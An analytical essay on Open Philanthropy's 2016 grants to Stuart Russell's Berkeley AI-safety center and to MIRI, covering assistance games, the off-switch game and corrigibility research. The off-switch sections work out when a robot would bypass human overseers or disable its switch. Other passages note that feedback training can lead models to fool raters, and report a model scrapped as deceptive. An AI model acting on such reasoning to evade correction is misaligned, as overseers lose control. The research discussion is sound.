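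Russell's earlier experience is evidence against the argument. The question "What if we do succeed?" had been in his textbook, the most widely used in the field, since 1994, but twenty years later he was still telling GiveWell that his colleagues paid little attention to it, so his prestige had not been enough by itself. He told Quanta Magazine that success had probably seemed too far away in the 1990s, and by 2016 AI was advancing much faster. Open Philanthropy was betting that his reputation would count for more now that the technology was closer and he would have money and students.

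Russell had also earned much of his standing before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took over the field. His early prize and his textbook date from the 1990s. In 2015 he spoke about deep learning as an informed observer, impressed by a network that had taught itself to play Atari games but noting that it failed at games that required thinking many steps ahead. A young researcher who trained neural networks might have respected him for his textbook without looking to him for a research topic.

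The best answer to this objection is the people who joined him. Pieter Abbeel was by then a leading researcher in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, and had used it to teach robots. Anca Dragan worked on how robots and people interact, which mattered for the center's research but does less to answer the objection. Russell's own reputation has also lasted. *Stuart Russell*, a recent biography from Cambridge's Bennett School, lists a research excellence award from the main international AI conference and a fellowship of the Royal Society, both received after the grant. But honours like these often reward old work, so they are weak evidence of influence over people who train neural networks.

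A more basic difficulty is that researchers can admire a scientist's work and still think the scientist is wrong about the future. The open letter did not show how many of them agreed with Russell. Its research priorities were broad enough that someone could sign out of concern about unemployment or self-driving cars, and Open Philanthropy said in its 2015 study that it was unsure how many signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control.

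But the center could do a lot of good without winning that argument. Russell could supervise students toward a degree that other departments would respect, whatever his colleagues thought of his forecasts. His reputation was therefore stronger evidence that students could safely enter the field than that established researchers would change their minds.

### Colleagues and students

Open Philanthropy also expected Russell to attract good people, and thought long-term support would make it easier for him to recruit. This assumes that the recruits would come to work on AI safety, not just to be at Berkeley with a famous professor.

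The seven academics who joined the center at its launch are fairly good evidence that Russell could attract other researchers. He had recommended one of them, Bart Selman, to GiveWell in 2014. Selman had also commented on the research priorities paper, which cites several papers by Joseph Halpern, another of the seven. Russell evidently recruited people he already knew had relevant interests. But all seven already had secure jobs, so they risked little by joining, and their joining doesn't show how much time they would spend on the center's work.

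Students and postdocs mattered more, because they would do most of the work. In a statement Conn quoted at the launch, Russell said he hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and start training them. Judging by his former students, he could do this well. But the money was also part of the attraction, and a less famous professor with five years of secure funding could have recruited good students too.

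Relying so much on Russell was risky, because he might have left Berkeley, fallen ill or lost interest, and the center's fundraising and public identity were tied to him. The other investigators reduced the risk, since several of them could have supervised the students already there, but it is much less clear that any of them would have wanted to run a center on AI safety. Open Philanthropy also believed that supporting Russell's work was worthwhile in itself, so the grant could have had some value even if the center disappointed. Russell is still the director ten years later, so nobody has yet had to find out whether the center could manage without him.

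### Speaking to the public

Open Philanthropy called Russell "an effective communicator" without specifying whether it meant with the public or with other researchers. He was good at explaining the problem to people outside AI. In March 2015 he flew to Texas for less than a day to lecture to a standing-room-only crowd of physicists. He told Quanta Magazine that a household robot without a proper grasp of human values might cook the cat for dinner if the fridge was empty and the children were hungry.

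This was an advantage only if more public attention would help, and Karnofsky worried that it might bring alarmist reporting and bad regulation. Russell was less likely than most advocates to encourage either. He regularly corrected the idea that the danger came from robots turning evil, and in 2014 he argued that regulating basic AI research would be a mistake.

But he could not control how newspapers presented him. The article he wrote with Hawking and others opened with a Johnny Depp film, and the headline named Hawking, a physicist, instead of Russell, the only author who worked on AI. A center that published technical papers would at least give journalists something else to write about. Russell's skill with the public seems the least important reason for choosing him for this grant, since he had plenty of invitations to speak without the grant.

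### Agreement is not evidence

Open Philanthropy liked Russell partly because he worried about "the specific risks we are most focused on". A funder that chooses an expert for agreeing with it can easily treat that agreement as evidence that it was right.

There was some danger of circularity in choosing Russell. His support for the idea of a value alignment problem had helped to change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk, and the 2015 study cited him when it dismissed the critics of Bostrom's book. Open Philanthropy then funded a center for him. Russell had also formed his views in contact with others who had persuaded Open Philanthropy. He credited Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with explaining how misaligned values could lead to catastrophe, and he advised both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial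 Intelligence*, an article published soon after the grant, reported that the institute had partly won Karnofsky over.

The ties extended to Open Philanthropy's staff. Dewey, who wrote the research priorities with Russell and Tegmark, was in charge of its work on AI risk by 2017, and Muehlhauser appears in the document's acknowledgements. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean Russell's and Open Philanthropy's opinions should not count as independent.

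Open Philanthropy's 2015 study shows how this kind of reasoning can go wrong. If the prominent researchers who signed the open letter wanted more work on loss of control, the staff saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, the staff took their signatures as a sign that experts were failing to examine the question, which was also a reason to worry. Each inference is defensible by itself, but together they meant that the letter could only strengthen Open Philanthropy's concern about the problem.

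In Russell's favour, he had started asking the question in 1994, long before there was any money in it and before Bostrom wrote his book. He also understood the technical arguments better than the people at Open Philanthropy who were evaluating them, so his agreement carried some weight. And a research center needs a director who believes in the research, so agreement was a reasonable qualification for the job. But Open Philanthropy would have been wrong if it had later cited the center it had paid for as evidence that mainstream academics shared its concern.

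## What research was the center meant to do?

All four research topics Open Philanthropy listed for the center concerned what people value and how a machine could act on it. Russell wants machines to learn people's values, instead of having programmers write them down, because he thinks nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and give each the right weight (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020).

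The list began with "value alignment" through inverse reinforcement learning, which means using people's actions to work out what they are trying to achieve. The center was to use several sources, such as text and video. Books, news reports and films record far more human behaviour than a laboratory could, including people's angry or approving reactions to what others have done.

Another topic was goals that depend on terms such as "health" and "death". A machine can't observe health directly and has to infer it from a pulse, a blood test or the patient's own account. If its reward depends on these readings, it may learn to improve them without helping the patient. These terms also lack exact definitions. A machine built to prevent deaths would need a way to decide whether a patient whose heart beats but whose brain has stopped working is still alive.

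The center might also study how human values are structured, and what follows from the fact that people are inconsistent and can only calculate so much. A machine that assumes people always choose the best means to their ends would wrongly conclude that a chess player who blunders wanted to lose, so it needs some account of how people make mistakes.

The last topic covered conceptual questions, including what an ideal value system would be like, whether values stay stable over time, and how to trade one person's interests off against another's. Russell later discussed such trade-offs in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*. He agreed that people's values differ but thought this "far from impossible to handle", and gave the example of a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. But adding utilities requires a common scale for how much different people want things, and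 philosophers and economists have long disputed whether one exists.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Russell had written about the idea since 1998, and Abbeel had worked on it since at least 2004, so the center's leaders already knew the topic well.

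The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks to a café may want coffee, warmth or company. Some methods use a rule to pick a single reward function from those that fit, while others assign a probability to each. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, with actions becoming rapidly less likely as their reward falls.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and then act on it. One is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. If it watched people in the morning and learned that they want coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of getting people what they want.

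The assumption that people act as if nobody were watching is harder to fix. A person making coffee efficiently doesn't stop to show where the spare supplies are, or explain what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate. An efficient demonstration can therefore teach a robot poorly, and a robot that expects efficiency will misread a person who is trying to teach it.

### The assistance game

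Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student at Berkeley, worked with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell to treat the problem as a game for two players who want the same thing, although only one of them knows what it is. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now often call it an assistance game.

Formally, the game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where:

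- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The actual parameter, θ, represents what the human wants, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- R is the reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, actions and θ.
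- P₀ is the joint probability distribution of the starting state and θ.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and get the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

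Because the players share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it, without a separate rule requiring either. The paper illustrates this with a person who wants a mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

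Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a stronger preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If the person gives up 0.02 on the first move by making one of each, the robot infers that they have almost no preference and makes 50 of each. The total value is then 51, about 4 more than if the person had started with two staples.

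Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot made better choices after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones. The human demonstrators were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show that real people teach this way.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything it needs to know. That is much easier than most problems with two players who know different things, but still so hard that for years researchers could solve only toy examples.

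The definition covers much less than Open Philanthropy's four topics. It has one human, whose wants never change, and both players can see the state of the world. It leaves out trade-offs among people, the stability of values, and terms like "health" that nobody can observe directly. The paper suggested groups of people with competing aims as a possible extension. Starting with the simplest case was reasonable, but solving the game would have left most of the work on the four topics still to do.

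### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. In their game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch.

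Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game to two possible outcomes in much the same way.)

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
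| Wait for a person who errs with probability e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e |

If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm and allows it otherwise. A person who errs with probability e will sometimes block a good action or allow a bad one. Once e rises above 0.4, waiting is worth less than 2, the value of acting, and a robot that aims to do what is best for the person will act without waiting for them.

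In this example, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action is also 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to people who err less often than it would by acting. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, it will ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. A larger possible loss makes it more cautious. If the action had a 1% chance of losing 500 instead of 10, the robot would defer to anyone who erred less than about 34% of the time.

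For a person who always judges correctly, the general result is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the standard theorem of decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. If the person makes mistakes and allows an action worth U with probability π(U), waiting is at least as good as the alternatives only if E[π(U) × U] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

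The result for a perfect judge requires that the robot's only goal is the person's utility, that the person knows what the action is worth, that waiting does no harm, and that the robot has no other way to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered the last assumption an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, find out what it needed and then decide for itself.

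They did not want robots to defer to everybody. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also couldn't get a safe and useful robot by making it as unsure as possible, because it would then be unable to pick out actions worth proposing.

### Why the agenda suited Open Philanthropy

The agenda suited a funder that wanted to make safety part of machine learning, because the research used mathematics already standard in AI: Markov decision processes, Bayesian inference and game theory. The problem also mattered for self-driving cars and personal assistants. The assistance-game paper appeared in 2016 at Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the field's main conferences.

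The agenda also addressed Karnofsky's worry about reward tampering. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so a robot that understood this would gain nothing by faking a reading. This connection is an inference. Open Philanthropy did not give it as a reason for the grant, although it did put inverse reinforcement learning at the top of its list.

The assistance-game paper first came out in June 2016, two months before the center launched, so the grant helped develop the idea but did not produce it. *The Off-Switch Game*, which followed in November, acknowledges support from both the center and the Open Philanthropy Project.

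The list omitted some of the problems that Karnofsky's advisers had described, such as how to make a system detect when its surroundings differ too much from those it was trained in. The center's eight investigators could not work on everything. Still, Open Philanthropy was worried about accidents in general, and its grant paid mostly for work on one cause of them.

### What if the robot misjudges the person?

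The robot itself estimates every number in the off-switch calculation. If it overestimates how often people make mistakes, or how well it knows what they want, it will bypass them even though its mathematics is correct. This is the main technical objection to the agenda. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", and left the effects of a wrong model to later work.

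Learning can make the problem worse. As the robot gathers evidence, it becomes less uncertain and so has less reason to defer to people. That is harmless if it has learned the right thing, but a robot with a wrong model of people can become confident in a wrong answer.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a simple example. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. With two blocks already stacked, the person can put the next one on top or at the side. Someone who wants an L might do either, while someone who wants the other shape would put it at the side.

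A block at the side is therefore only weak evidence for the other shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that the person wants an L, it will still think an L is more likely afterwards and will complete one by putting the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes an L by adding one at the side. A person who wants the other shape cannot get it, even though the robot is trying to help and reasons by the rules of probability.

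Their remedy is a robot that expects people to choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted an L would put the block on top, because that would remove all doubt, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the other shape. They proved that for a certain class of games, this lets a person communicate any goal in one move, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

But a robot that expects teaching can go wrong when the person is only doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that this mismatch is worse than the reverse, in which a person teaches a robot that doesn't expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their kind of robot still responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their evidence is a block-building example, which is very different from people's ordinary behaviour.

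A robot can be uncertain about a person's judgment as well as their wishes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents each person by a utility function and random errors, and the robot has to allow for both. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. That is a good reason to avoid systems that ignore their own uncertainty, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a robot will defer.

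Some of the agenda's founders have argued that a robot is sometimes right to disobey. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders literally. This is true of the toddler in the car. The result is much less reassuring when the robot has to decide for itself who is too irrational to obey. It also assumes that the robot has a good model of the person, which, according to the objection, it may lack.

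The off-switch result also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve human interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, and these agents would not need to be uncertain about their goals. Either approach might be useful because it depends less on a correct model of people, but neither provides a way to make a machine helpful.

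### Assistance games since 2025

While assistance games remained mostly theoretical, AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Like assistance games, this method learns from people, but the model's reward is the rating. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note that the method can encourage a model to fool the raters and gives the model little reason to ask what a user means. They acknowledge that researchers had "largely dismissed" assistance games for complex tasks because they were so hard to compute.

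Their paper is the best evidence so far that the idea can work on a larger scale. Russell and Dragan co-wrote it, and an Open Philanthropy grant to the center helped fund it. In the paper, an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A standard learning algorithm did almost nothing useful, because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to stop building. Another method worked better. It trains one network to predict both the goal and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to plan ahead.

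In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3%. Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When the new assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

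Much of this success depended on a good model of human players. The authors compared eight models and found that those based purely on maximising reward predicted people's actions badly. The best ones combined planning with imitation of recorded players. People building houses in a game are probably much easier to predict than people running companies or governments. The authors did not compare their assistant with one fully trained on human feedback, because that method didn't suit the game. They measured how helpful the assistant was, and helpfulness in the game is only weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would let people switch it off.

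Researchers outside Berkeley have since applied the framework to language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides whether to ask the user a question or go ahead. It adapts the off-switch calculation to questions, estimating how much an answer would improve the result and asking only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

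The agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on household planning tasks, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when they reasoned for longer. Another language model played the users, so the gains may not be as large with people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) advances the theory by giving efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn, over repeated interactions, to work together almost as well as possible.

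Russell has become more critical of the word "alignment". In October 2026 he spoke to The Information after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," he said. According to a Ukrainian report on the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that building machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want is unattainable. He regretted using the term "alignment" in 2014.

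Russell has not given up on assistance games, which he proposed for machines that don't know exactly what people want. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argued that this uncertainty would make machines easier to control and more deferential. But his hopes seem to have narrowed. In 2014 he wanted provable alignment, and the 2016 paper ended with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". If machines will never fully learn what people want, the case for assistance games depends on how machines behave while they are still partly wrong about people, where the theory is weakest. Russell also told The Information that governments should have to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.

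## Why did Berkeley receive eleven times as much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute?

In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and just over eleven times as much for the new center at Berkeley. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it was writing in depth about value alignment by 2001, when almost nobody else was.

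Most of the gap comes from the length of the grants. The Berkeley grant covered five years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates MIRI's award to August 2016, and MIRI (2016) announced it on 6 September as money for "the coming year", with a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy also discussed the amount as a yearly figure. Per year, Berkeley received about $1.11 million and MIRI $0.5 million, a ratio of 2.2.

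MIRI also needed the grant less than Russell's center did. It was already spending nearly $2 million a year, had at least $2.4 million in reserve and expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy. It would have carried on without the grant, whereas Russell's center depended on new money.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's main research agenda, which it called "agent foundations", was about how an ideal reasoner should think and decide, setting aside whether a real computer could run such a reasoner. Much of the work dealt with logical uncertainty. Under ordinary probability theory, a reasoner can be unsure about the weather but must be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. A reasoner that knows the definition of pi would therefore have to know its trillionth digit. One that hasn't calculated the digit should give each possible digit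 a probability of about 1/10, and MIRI wanted a theory that would assign probabilities in this way to any mathematical claim, including claims about what a computer program will do.

Another problem concerned a program that checks a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel proved that a consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy. Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI did not expect advanced AI to consist of theorem provers. He considered logic the simplest setting for studying reasoners that can't work out everything their beliefs imply, and he thought designers would need to understand such reasoning to make very capable systems safe.

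### The review

Open Philanthropy investigated this research much more thoroughly than usual for a grant of this size. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at UC Berkeley who had collaborated with MIRI. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, which MIRI had not yet written up. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

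Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described the different jobs of the academics and the advisers in an email that Soares later published. The academics were to judge how sound, new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the theory of reasoning. The advisers were to judge whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI. This division fits Karnofsky's view, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk.

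Both groups found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce as much in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. This seems like a reason to put such research in a university, although Open Philanthropy did not connect it to Berkeley.

The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that check their successors. Their software can reason about a chain of proof-checking programs, each of which checks proofs about the next. The chain can be any chosen length, but each extra level requires a stronger assumption in set theory. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background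 to start such a project immediately.

The advisers disagreed about how useful this piece of MIRI's work was. One thought it was about as promising as other safety research, such as the proposals to the Future of Life Institute. The other considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected future AI to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

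The advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Karnofsky worried most about that scenario, and it looks much more likely now than in 2016, since deep learning produced today's most capable systems. In 2023, MIRI shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication.

### Why MIRI got anything

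Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure, probably for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but Open Philanthropy decided against it, mainly because of the reviews. It chose $500,000 as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to offer similar amounts to good academics in the field, though not to the very best.

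Open Philanthropy gave to MIRI partly because it doubted its own verdict on MIRI's research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about it. If the research was better than it looked, Open Philanthropy's money would matter a lot, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about how hard safety would be, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to look for ways standard approaches could fail.

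Other reasons for supporting MIRI had little to do with the research under review. The advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem. They also wanted to compensate its senior staff for the time spent on the review, and expected to ask for more of their time.

MIRI's relations with other researchers counted against it. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or afraid to work on safety in case others associated them with MIRI. Only one of MIRI's staff, a recent hire, had much hands-on machine-learning experience. A funder that wanted machine-learning researchers to accept AI safety would naturally have seen Russell as a better representative of the subject.

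### The two write-ups compared

| | Berkeley | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Russell's record, and the expected benefits of an academic center | Five papers or results, long talks with staff, and MIRI's past influence |
| Outside review of research | None reported | Seven professors and a graduate student |
| Reputation among AI researchers | A reason to give | A reason for caution |
| Commitment | Five years | One year, with a strong chance of a second |
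| Conditions for later support | None stated | A stronger case for the research, or new benefits of another kind |
| Reservations | None listed | Several, starting with the research itself |

Open Philanthropy planned a fuller reassessment after two years. To keep its funding then, MIRI would probably need to make a clearer case that agent foundations was relevant, produce impressive results from its newer machine-learning agenda, or do good in some other way.

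The Berkeley center did not exist yet, so it had no papers to review, but its founders had already released papers, including one on assistance games. Open Philanthropy could have asked the same advisers whether more work like that paper would make AI safer. Its write-up on Berkeley doesn't mention any such review. The staff may have discussed the research privately. They also had a particular reason to publish more about MIRI, because many donors wanted a frank assessment of it and found it hard to make one themselves.

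One reasonable defence of the difference is that other computer scientists had been reviewing Russell's work for thirty years, and his reputation reflected their opinions. MIRI's research often fell outside any academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy had to commission reviews to get comparable information. But Russell's reputation came mostly from work on other problems, so it was weak evidence that learning human values from behaviour was the right approach to safety. Open Philanthropy published a direct examination of MIRI's approach but not of Russell's.

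### MIRI's objections

Soares had predicted lukewarm reviews. He gave "Inductive Coherence", one of the papers on logical uncertainty, a 20% chance of a "good" verdict from an outside reviewer, and a companion paper an 8% chance. He did not find either paper especially compelling by itself.

"Inductive Coherence" gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The other paper gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in pi. Soares thought the interesting discovery was that the obvious methods for these two tasks conflicted. Trying to reconcile them led MIRI to a more general method called logical induction, the unpublished fifth result.

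Soares's broader objection was that MIRI deliberately chose problems that were "an awkward fit for academia", because universities would neglect them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argued in comments that Soares included with his own that the ideas most useful for safety would have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." A MIRI donor also thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it.

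Soares also had grounds to question the selection. Open Philanthropy said the five results were among those MIRI considered its best. But Soares counted the two papers on logical uncertainty as one result, and his own top five included a paper that was not among Open Philanthropy's five, on how agents can learn to predict one another. He gave that paper a better than 40% chance of impressing an outside reviewer.

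Some of the criticism was about rigor rather than academic taste. One reviewer found several problems in the main proof of the companion paper. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. He thought the reviewers' criticisms were generally reasonable, and attributed his disagreement with the advisers to two other questions. He was more pessimistic than they were about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first.

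Open Philanthropy acknowledged MIRI's warning that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but an outside funder would also have had almost no evidence except MIRI's own account. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers.

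Dewey later gave a better answer, observing that the reviewers had generally described the papers' aims accurately, which would be surprising if they had disliked the work because they misunderstood it. He also gave more weight to the technical advisers, who took AI risk seriously and had discussed MIRI's ideas in depth. In 2017 he estimated that this research had about a 10% chance of proving very helpful, and thought that was enough to justify funding some of it.

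### The larger grant of 2017

In October 2017, before two years had passed, Open Philanthropy (2017) reassessed MIRI and recommended $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, more than the Berkeley center was getting annually.

The main reason was a single, very favourable review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. At least one close adviser rated this researcher as outstanding, and Open Philanthropy said the machine-learning community in general did too. Open Philanthropy's staff had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was so excited about MIRI's work.

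Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. The review made it more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which is the usual argument for hits-based giving. By then Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in AI safety, so it was less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly.

Open Philanthropy now wanted to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half, so that the organisations it supported would stay independent and other donors would have a reason to contribute.

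In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. Its view of the arguments for and against MIRI had changed little, but it let a committee on support for effective altruism set the amount. MIRI announced another $7.7 million in 2020. By the end of that year, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $14.6 million for MIRI, compared with less than $5.8 million in direct grants to the Berkeley center.

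### Academic standing and the burden of proof

These later grants are strong evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to give large sums to non-academics. Even in 2016, it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which was more than Berkeley's annual amount.

Academic standing seems to have mattered more for how much evidence each recipient had to provide. Russell's reputation helped secure five years of funding with no published review of his research, while MIRI had to submit its papers to twelve reviewers for one year of funding. Standing also affected whose opinion Open Philanthropy trusted. MIRI's own researchers could not settle Open Philanthropy's doubts about logical induction, but one admired machine-learning researcher could reduce them considerably.

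It is unclear from the two grants how much of the difference came from reputation alone, because an academic reputation was directly useful for the Berkeley center's purpose, while MIRI wanted money to expand a research programme that the advisers doubted. A fairer test would be a professor as eminent as Russell whose safety research had received reviews as poor as MIRI's, but Open Philanthropy published no such case in 2016.

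## How were the amount and the terms set?

Open Philanthropy published the budget figures it had considered but did not explain how it got from them to $5,555,550. Russell estimated that with full funding the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later grow to roughly $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1,111,110 a year. All rows below the first in this table are calculated from those numbers.

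| | First year | Full size |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's estimate | $1.5–2 million | About $7 million a year |
| Share covered by an average year of the grant | 56–74% | About 16% |
| Amount still to find each year | $0.39–0.89 million | About $5.9 million |
| Time the whole grant would last by itself | 2.8–3.7 years | Between nine and ten months |

Open Philanthropy therefore paid to start a small center rather than to run the full-size one Russell eventually wanted. If the center grew to that size, other donors would have to supply about five-sixths of its money. A new center could not have spent $7 million right away anyway, because it first had to find the people.

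The odd total may have a simpler explanation. Taking 10% off $1,111,110 a year leaves $999,999, so someone may have settled on $1 million a year for the center and added enough to cover a 10% university charge. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for students of Jacob Steinhardt, by then a Berkeley professor, and taking 10% off that leaves $999,900. This is only an inference, but if it is right, the amount was based more on a round number than on Russell's budget.

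### Russell's other money

Russell already had three sources of funding for his own research and his students' work:

- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute
- about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military
- about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, spread over ten years

The Leverhulme Trust was also funding a new AI centre at Cambridge with a branch at Berkeley, so its money was probably for Russell's part in that centre.

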